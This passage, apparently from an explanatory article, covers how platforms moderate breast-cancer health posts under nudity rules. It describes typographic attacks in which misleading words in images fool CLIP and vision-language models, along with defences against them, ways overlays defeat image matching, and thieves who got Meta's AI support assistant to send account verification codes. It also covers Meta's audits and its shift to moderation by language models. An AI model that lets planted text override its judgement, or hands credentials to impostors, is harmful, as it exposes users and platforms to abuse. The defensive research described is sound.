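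Most defences make the model less sensitive to text in an image. CLIP's image encoder has many attention heads, which gather different kinds of information from across the picture, and some gather mainly text. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds these heads and suppresses them without retraining the model. The method is meant for uses where manipulation through text is a greater danger than failing to read the text.

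Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found a quicker way to identify the heads. They added text to 1,280 unlabelled pictures and measured which heads drew most on the areas with text. Finding the heads took less than a minute. The researchers tested the method on five versions of CLIP and four sets of pictures with misleading words:

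| Defence | Average accuracy with misleading words, across the four sets |
|---|---|
| None | 51% to 58% |
| Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that requires training | 64% to 70% |
| *Dyslexify* | 67% to 73% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 72% to 79% |

All three defences scored about 81% on ordinary pictures, and Liu and colleagues report that theirs cost less than 1% in accuracy.

The benefit largely disappeared in full vision-language models. Accuracy under attack rose from 70.1% to 71.7% for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and from 48.2% to 49.8% for one version of Google's Gemma 3, but hardly changed for InternVL3.5. Liu and colleagues had to switch the heads off completely in these models, a cruder intervention that may explain part of the difference.

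Suppressing the heads on every picture also affects pictures whose text is harmless or useful. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the same team proposed suppressing a head only when its output is much stronger than usual for pictures without text. This left accuracy on ordinary pictures almost unchanged. But a strong response shows that a picture contains text, whether or not the text is misleading, so a clearly labelled symptom guide could trigger suppression as easily as a false label.

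Another defence works on models whose inner workings are secret. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, first tested whether the appearance or the meaning of the words caused the errors. Two models answered questions about 600 pictures with 88.9% accuracy without misleading words and 57.1% with them. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing the look of the words raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing their meaning raised it to 86.6%.

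QuISE therefore replaces any influential words with irrelevant ones. It makes two edited versions of the picture, each with different replacements, and asks the model the same question about both. If the two answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original picture. Across four vision-language models, this corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by misleading words and made only 0.5% to 1.1% of correct answers wrong.

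QuISE keeps the model's original answer when the two edited copies produce different answers. This protects questions such as what a sign says, because replacing the sign's words with two different phrases should produce two different answers. It would protect moderation decisions much less well. If the question is whether a symptom guide breaks the nudity rule, replacing the health text removes the explanation from both copies, so the model may answer "yes" both times. QuISE would then adopt the wrong answer because the two answers matched.

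In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue against treating text in images mainly as a threat. A self-driving car, for example, should ignore a misleading word next to the road but still read the speed limit. Their benchmark includes two kinds of question about the same scene, one that requires recognising an object and one that requires reading text, both with and without misleading words in the image. Models that could read well still relied too much on misleading words, and defences that suppressed text made the models worse at questions that required reading. The researchers also trained a model on both kinds of question to teach it when text was relevant.

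*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that accepts instructions. The encoder was harder to mislead when instructed to ignore text, and when instructed to read text, it represented the words instead of the object.

An encoder like this would suit the violation detector and context check described earlier. The detector could score the photograph without using the overlay, so a false medical label would not lower the score. The context check could compare the overlay's text with the photograph, though a false label could still cause an error in this check.

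In these tests, models mostly had to name objects or answer questions about a scene, not apply a nudity rule, so the percentages don't predict how often a false cancer label would work on a moderation system. Lu and colleagues found that words mattered most when they were relevant to the question, so "breast cancer" could strongly affect a model that has to decide whether nudity is medical.

Text also strongly affected the safety checks of commercial image editors. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested several systems on safe and unsafe pictures with different editing instructions. Google's system allowed 13% of requests with harmful instructions and OpenAI's allowed 18%, and each rate differed by less than half a percentage point between safe and unsafe pictures. Refusing a harmful instruction whatever the picture shows may be reasonable, but in one example both systems agreed to edit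 a violent picture because the instruction was neutral.

### When an overlay hides the picture or prevents a match

A graphic that covers part of a picture can bring the picture within the rules, for example by hiding a nipple. An overlay is a problem when it hides enough to confuse a classifier but people can still tell what the picture shows.

Overlays can also interfere with image matching, which platforms use to find copies of pictures they have already banned. Matching software turns each picture into a list of numbers and searches for similar stored lists. It doesn't need to identify what the picture shows, but any edit changes the numbers. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2021) argued that researchers wrongly considered copy detection solved, because it remained difficult at large scale and against people who try to defeat it.

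Scale alone makes false matches a serious problem. In the final round of the competition, entrants compared 50,000 pictures with a million stored ones, or 50 billion possible pairs. Only 10,000 of the 50,000 were copies. A program that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce 50,000 false matches, five times the number of real ones.

*Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) reports that cropped pictures and pictures placed inside unrelated ones were the hardest for entries to match. The best entry still recovered about 80% of the originals that covered less than a fifth of the new picture. Each additional edit reduced performance by more than the one before, so a program that works well on pictures with only a border or only an emoji may still fail when a picture has both.

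The leading entrants all used data augmentation, training their programs on altered pictures, including ones with added text and emoji. Some also built software to find the edges of an overlaid picture so they could compare that part by itself.

*AugLy* (2022), a free software library, provides more than 100 alterations for this purpose, modelled on what people do to pictures, video, audio and text online. It can add words or emoji to a picture, put it in a meme layout, or make it look like a screenshot of a social media page. The competition's organisers used AugLy to make about 60% of the test pictures, and people edited the rest by hand.

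Augmentation helps most against the alterations developers include in training. Papakipos and colleagues noticed that some entries did badly on certain simple edits, probably because the entrants had not trained on them. The organisers had held some alterations back until the final round because users keep inventing new ones. Most new edits are innocent, such as a new filter or meme format, but a matching program has to handle them too.

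A match shows that two pictures are the same, but not that people posted them for the same purpose. That is enough for images banned in every context, such as child abuse images, but not for adult nudity, where a health exception may apply. If a platform stored a clinical photograph after removing it from one post, automatic matching could remove every symptom guide that used it.

Augmenting training data creates a similar difficulty. Developers usually add an overlay to an image and keep the original label, which trains the classifier to ignore the overlay. This is right for a sexual photograph with an emoji or a false cancer caption added. But in the example of the four posts, adding health text to the clinical photograph changes the correct decision from removing it to leaving it up. A program that added the text automatically and kept the old label would train the classifier to remove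 genuine health posts, so a person has to check the label whenever the added words could explain the picture.

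## What do platforms use instead of an exemption, and how well does it work?

Meta has tried to recognise genuine health posts and treat them more carefully, rather than exempt every post that mentions breast cancer. At first it sent more of them to human reviewers. Since 2025 it has also raised its thresholds for automatic removal and given a growing share of decisions to large language models, which can apply a written rule to a post.

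### More human review

In July 2021 Meta improved how Instagram uses text to recognise posts about breast cancer. Meta says this helped send an extra 2,500 posts to human reviewers between 25 February and 27 March 2023, all of which it would previously have removed. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) gives a lower figure, also from Meta, of 1,000 posts between 21 March and 18 April 2023. It adds that Meta developed a health content classifier that is better at identifying breast cancer context.

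The two periods are about equally long and overlap by a week, but the first figure averages roughly 80 posts a day and the second 35. Neither page explains the difference. There may have been fewer such posts in April, or Meta may have counted different things.

Both figures count posts sent to reviewers, not posts saved from wrongful removal. The change worked very well if 2,400 of the 2,500 were genuine health posts, but if only 100 were, reviewers spent most of their time on ordinary nudity. Either result is possible in the earlier worked example of human review, depending on how many evaders use the phrase. Meta also did not say how many genuine posts the reviewers removed by mistake.

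It also did not say how many health posts its systems kept removing without review. The extra reviews dealt with most of the problem if the systems wrongly removed another 500 posts in the same month, but with very little of it if they wrongly removed 25,000. Neither period included October, when the awareness campaign runs.

### Fifteen posts that Meta still removed

In October and November 2024, more than three years after the improvements, fifteen users in eleven countries posted about breast cancer on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta removed the posts for nudity. Six posts contained drawings of symptoms and invited readers to examine themselves. Five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four showed women's nipples in photographs, with captions about the pictured people's experience of the disease. Meta restored all fifteen posts after the Board raised them. The Board published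 its decision in May 2025.

The scar and tattoo posts used hashtags such as #breastcancer and #mastectomy, and the four personal stories used hashtags for the Pink October campaign, so a full keyword exemption would probably have kept several of them up. Either Meta's detection of health context missed these words or gave them too little weight, or human reviewers made the mistake. Neither Meta nor the Board said whether software or people removed the posts, and better detection would help only if software did.

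The error rate can't be estimated from fifteen mistakes, because the Board sees only posts whose users keep appealing. There could have been a few dozen wrongful removals that autumn or many thousands. The Oversight Board accepted that Meta had carried out its 2021 recommendation on text overlay, but it thought the errors showed a need for the human appeals and regular audits it had also requested. Meta had declined the request on appeals. In the Board's view, Meta had never addressed the request on audits, because it had answered that request together with the text overlay recommendation and did not discuss the audit.

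### How a random audit would measure the error rate

An audit starts with a random sample of removed posts, which reviewers judge again without relying on the first decision. If they find that a share $\hat p$ of $n$ posts was permitted, the true share of mistakes is, with 95% confidence, roughly within

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For example, 180 mistakes in a sample of 2,000 give an error rate of 9%, with a range of 7.7% to 10.3%. The width of the range depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many posts the platform removed, so even a company as large as Meta can use a small sample. Halving the width requires a sample four times as large.

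Meta now publishes a measure of this kind. Its *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples posts it has acted on and estimates what percentage broke the rules. Two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. Social Media Today quotes Meta as reporting that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. By those figures, about 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were mistakes.

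Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. This figure looks far better because it is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, almost none of which anyone would consider removing. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

These averages cover too many kinds of post to show how health posts fare. In the earlier invented example, a platform correctly removes 950,000 posts a month for nudity and wrongly removes 2,000 of the 10,000 genuine posts about breast cancer. Its precision is 99.8%. If it wrongly removed all 10,000, its precision would still be 99.0%.

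Meta recognises part of this problem in *False Positive Volume* (2025), which describes how the company estimates its total number of mistakes. Meta measures precision separately for each type of harm, because a figure dominated by spam would be misleading for, say, threats of violence. But where a category has too few samples, it uses the precision of the next larger category. If a platform likewise applied the overall nudity figure to the 11,500 removed posts that contain "breast cancer" in the example's 1% case, it would estimate 24 mistakes, when the real number is 2,000.

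Platforms can fix this by sampling health posts separately. In the example, a sample of 1,000 removed posts that all contain the phrase would include about 174 genuine ones. The platform could then estimate that it had wrongly removed between about 1,700 and 2,300 genuine posts. If it also sampled posts with the phrase that are still up, it could work out the share of genuine posts it wrongly removed, which is the error rate that matters to a charity and is 20% here.

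An audit by keyword would miss pictures of symptoms if the software can't read the words in them. It would also miss any error that the auditors share with the original reviewers. Several reviewers in turn misjudged the video about drugs in labour, so outside doctors or patient groups could check some of the sample.

### Fewer removals from January 2025

In a broader change announced in January 2025, Meta said it would focus its automated searches on illegal and highly damaging material and rely more on user reports for less severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains why. The company had been removing millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that, excluding large spam attacks, one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

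Meta audited its automated systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes. It raised the thresholds of others, gave some classifiers more evidence, and in some cases required more than one layer of review before a removal. It reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while the amount of rule-breaking material people saw stayed about the same for most rules. Bullying and harassment rose slightly on Facebook, as did violent and graphic content.

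Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that Meta did not explain how it calculated the reduction. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, argues that the reduction partly reflects less enforcement. A platform that makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 removals can halve its mistakes by making only 500 removals, without becoming more accurate. Meta did report acting on less content under a range of rules.

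Fewer removals still benefit people who post symptom guides, whatever the reason for the drop. Higher thresholds protect genuine posts without giving evaders a word that exempts theirs. However, they also make padding easier and do little for posts that score as high as the Brazilian picture probably did. The fifteen posts came before these changes, so they can't show whether health posts did better afterwards. Breast Cancer Now's complaint about October 2026 suggests that the problem continued.

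### More advanced AI from March 2026

By early 2025, Meta had begun testing large language models trained on its Community Standards for enforcement. It also used them to take posts out of the queue for human review when the posts were very likely to be permitted. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied human moderators.

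Meta says it compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, and keeps monitoring the system afterwards. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught twice as many violations as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. That is the published result closest to health posts, but solicitation falls under a different rule, and a system could get much better at detecting it without learning to recognise a symptom guide.

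Meta has since used language models on nudity as well. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta credits them with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence is the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, so it measures what the platform missed. It doesn't count posts removed by mistake, so a system that removed every nude picture, including those in health posts, would do very well on it.

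The prevalence figure can also change because of how reviewers label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that nudity on Instagram had appeared to rise in late 2025 because Meta changed how it trained its reviewers and organised their work, which affected their labelling. The same update announced that Meta was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, they may miss the same violations, which the prevalence figure would then leave out.

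### Staff cuts and errors later in 2026

By June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. These figures come from the Financial Times, as cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). The 2021 remedy for breast cancer posts was to send them to a person. If a model now does the reviewing, the remedy depends on how well that model understands health context.

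One Meta insider said the AI moderation models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In November, staff told The Guardian that some moderation teams had lost half their people, that the systems handled nuance badly, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes one employee who found that whole teams they needed to contact no longer existed.

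Meta rejected this account, saying that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, and that users can appeal. The claim is plausible, since tired reviewers working through long queues make many mistakes. But a 13% reduction still leaves 870 mistakes where people would have made 1,000, and we can't tell from an average which posts those mistakes affect. Mistakes on health posts could increase even if the total falls.

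A model also repeats its mistakes more consistently than human reviewers do. If a hundred reviewers each see one copy of a symptom guide, a few may remove it, but a single model will probably make the same decision on all hundred copies. According to HuffPost Greece, one employee made a similar point, that automated systems work so fast that one error can affect many users before anybody notices.

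Counts of wrongly restricted accounts rose sharply in 2026, but they are weak evidence about the new models. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The group can count only the cases it hears about, and Meta said most of the account removals in Brazil complied with court orders or election rules.

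Other widely reported errors had causes besides language models. When Instagram suspended the account of the American protest coalition No Kings for about 90 minutes in October, Meta first blamed unusually high activity and then its network security systems. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when The New York Times asked Meta in July about five wrongly banned accounts, the company said its older tools had banned all five. That answer defends the new models, but it does not justify how Meta handled appeals. Camille Hanson, one of about five account owners in the coverage, ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta denied her appeal after a week and told her she could not ask for another review.

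In its March announcements, Meta promised that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. The Board had asked in 2021 and again in 2025 for a person to review appeals over single removed posts, but the announcements did not include this.

### How a language model applies a written rule

An ordinary classifier learns the health exception only from examples, and breast cancer posts are rare. A language model can read the exception itself. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual arrangement. The platform joins an instruction $\mathcal I$, the policy $\mathcal P$ and the content of the post $\mathcal C$ into one prompt, $q$. The model then produces a label, its reasoning, and a probability that the post breaks the policy. The platform acts when

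$$P_\theta(y=1\mid q)>\tau$$

where $y=1$ means a violation, $\theta$ stands for the model's learned settings, and $\tau$ is the threshold.

For the Brazilian picture, the prompt would contain the nudity rule, its health exception, and the picture with its Portuguese labels. The model could note that the picture shows uncovered nipples, that the rule permits these in posts that educate people about a disease, and that each label names a symptom visible in the photograph above it. It should then give the post a low probability of breaking the rule, even if its training data contained no similar post.

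The model still uses a threshold, so it still produces false positives and false negatives. The advantage shrinks if the platform then trains the model on old decisions. Meta's models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder, so they can repeat reviewers' mistakes as ordinary classifiers do.

More detailed rules help. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a system that drafts detailed moderation policies, which two small language models then applied. The average F1 score rose from 0.752 to 0.792 for one model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for the other. Gains were largest for violence, harassment and self-harm, where a short definition leaves much open to interpretation. Giving the models human-written examples instead produced averages of only 0.707 and 0.741. A health exception is also open to interpretation, so a policy that explains what counts as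 educating people about a disease should work better than one that only lists "breast cancer awareness".

Language models moderate real social media posts better than older systems do, but they still make many mistakes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from Bluesky. When given the written policy, the models reached an F1 score of 0.60 on randomly chosen posts, nearly triple the score of Bluesky's own moderation system. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), a model given the full policy scored 92% on posts that moderators had acted on but 52% on random posts.

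Much of that gap could exist because violations are rare. Suppose a model catches 90% of rule-breaking posts and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. In a test with 500 of each, it catches 450 and wrongly flags 5, for an F1 of 0.94. Among 10,000 random posts, of which 100 break the rules, it catches 90 and wrongly flags 99. Its F1 falls to 0.62, and more than half the posts it flags are permitted, although its error rates haven't changed. A platform that tests a model mainly on clear violations will therefore overestimate how well it works on everyday posts.

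Human reviewers may still do better than models when a decision depends on context. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared human reviewers with models that read pictures and text, testing how well each judged whether videos were suitable to advertise beside. The reviewers were more accurate, especially in complicated cases. But much stronger models have appeared since, and a senior member of the human team checked the reviewers' work, which may have favoured decisions that followed the team's own habits. Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes could still be right, because it comes from newer models, different rules and different reviewers, but the study's result is a reason to ask for Meta's comparison on difficult posts as well as the average.

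### Why a stated purpose is still only a claim

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and that language models judge posts using a distorted picture of how people used language in the past. Developers can update a model to handle new slang, but intention is a harder problem because the post doesn't contain it. A caption that reads "for breast cancer awareness" shows only the purpose the author wants readers to believe, which may not be the real one.

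Better comprehension doesn't solve this problem, because a model that understands explanations well can also give a good fake explanation more weight than a cruder classifier would. YouTube's human reviewers at first allowed Nazi propaganda that carried educational disclaimers. Account names can be misleading too. The prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* includes the user's name, which could help a model recognise a hospital. But users choose their own names, and one of the nude yoga channels had taken the name of a real school.

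A platform can write its policy so that the model checks a post's stated purpose. The instruction could ask what a reader would learn from the post and which part of the picture the words explain, rather than whether the post says it is educational. An evader could still pass by producing a convincing lesson, but that takes more work than typing a phrase that claims an educational purpose.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

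The platform can look for evidence in the picture, the account's history, or the account holder's identity. All three are harder to fake than a phrase, but each excludes some genuine users who post.

| Evidence | What an evader has to do | Genuine posters it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The words "breast cancer" | type them | people who post without words or in a language the system reads badly |
| Words that match the picture | make or copy a real health picture | patients whose photographs show no visible symptom |
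| The account's history | build up, buy or hijack an account | people who post about health once |
| A verified health organisation | hijack its account or deceive the verifier | patients, small groups and unregistered campaigns |

Agreement between a post's text and its picture is the only one of the stronger signals that an unknown user with a new account can supply. It works well for labelled symptom guides and many pictures of mastectomy scars. It works badly when a woman shares an ordinary photograph of her breasts and writes about her diagnosis, because the photograph may not look medical. Four of the fifteen posts in the Board's 2025 decision combined nipples with a personal story. The platform also has to pay for a model that examines the picture closely, at least for flagged posts.

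Building an account history takes an evader time. Meta already uses posting patterns and profile details to detect people who impersonate public figures, and a platform could similarly favour accounts that have posted health information for years. But people steal accounts, and a stolen account keeps its good record. In 2026 thieves got Meta's AI support assistant to send verification codes to addresses they controlled. Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) puts the number of Instagram accounts broken into at about 20,000, while Constantin gives 34,000 for what appears to be the same attack.

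An account's record can also be wrong. If a platform mistakenly removes a patient's post and gives her a strike, that strike makes it more likely that her next post will be mistakenly removed too. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. A platform that relies on history therefore has to erase strikes when it reverses a decision, but mistaken strikes it never learns about will remain.

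Favouring established accounts can hurt everyone else even if the platform doesn't intend it. Suppose that 40% of genuine health posts come from accounts with a long record of posting about health, but only 1% of fake ones do. Such a record then multiplies the odds that a post is genuine by 40. The lack of a record multiplies them by about 0.6, because it applies to 60% of genuine posts and 99% of fakes. A classifier that learns from both facts will therefore rate a post from a patient who posts only once as slightly more likely to be fake. The platform could avoid this by using account history only to protect posts and judging the rest with a model that isn't given it, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat.

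Verification gives the strongest protection for the least work per post. The platform checks once that an account belongs to a cancer charity or hospital, then sends its flagged posts to a human reviewer instead of removing them. The threat of losing that status deters misuse by organisations with a reputation to protect. The checking itself takes work, because someone has to decide which organisations qualify in every country, including places where patient groups have no formal registration, and keep out sellers of false cures who call themselves health organisations.

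Verification does not help a patient who posts a photograph of her own scar. If she shared a verified charity's symptom guide, the platform could recognise it by image matching, but her own photograph would have no match. Asking for medical records would exclude people who have only just found a lump, and everyone else would have to give private health information to an advertising company to post a picture the rules already allow.

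For the patient, the most useful safeguard is an appeal in which she can explain the post to someone who knows the exception. An evader can lie in an appeal too, but has to do so for each post, to a person who can compare the explanation with the picture. The platform has to pay reviewers, and the patient has to wait for a decision, which may come after an awareness month has ended. Evidence of identity helps little if nobody looks at it. Rodney sent Meta her identity documents, complained to an American regulator and wrote to the company's staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until The New York Times intervened.
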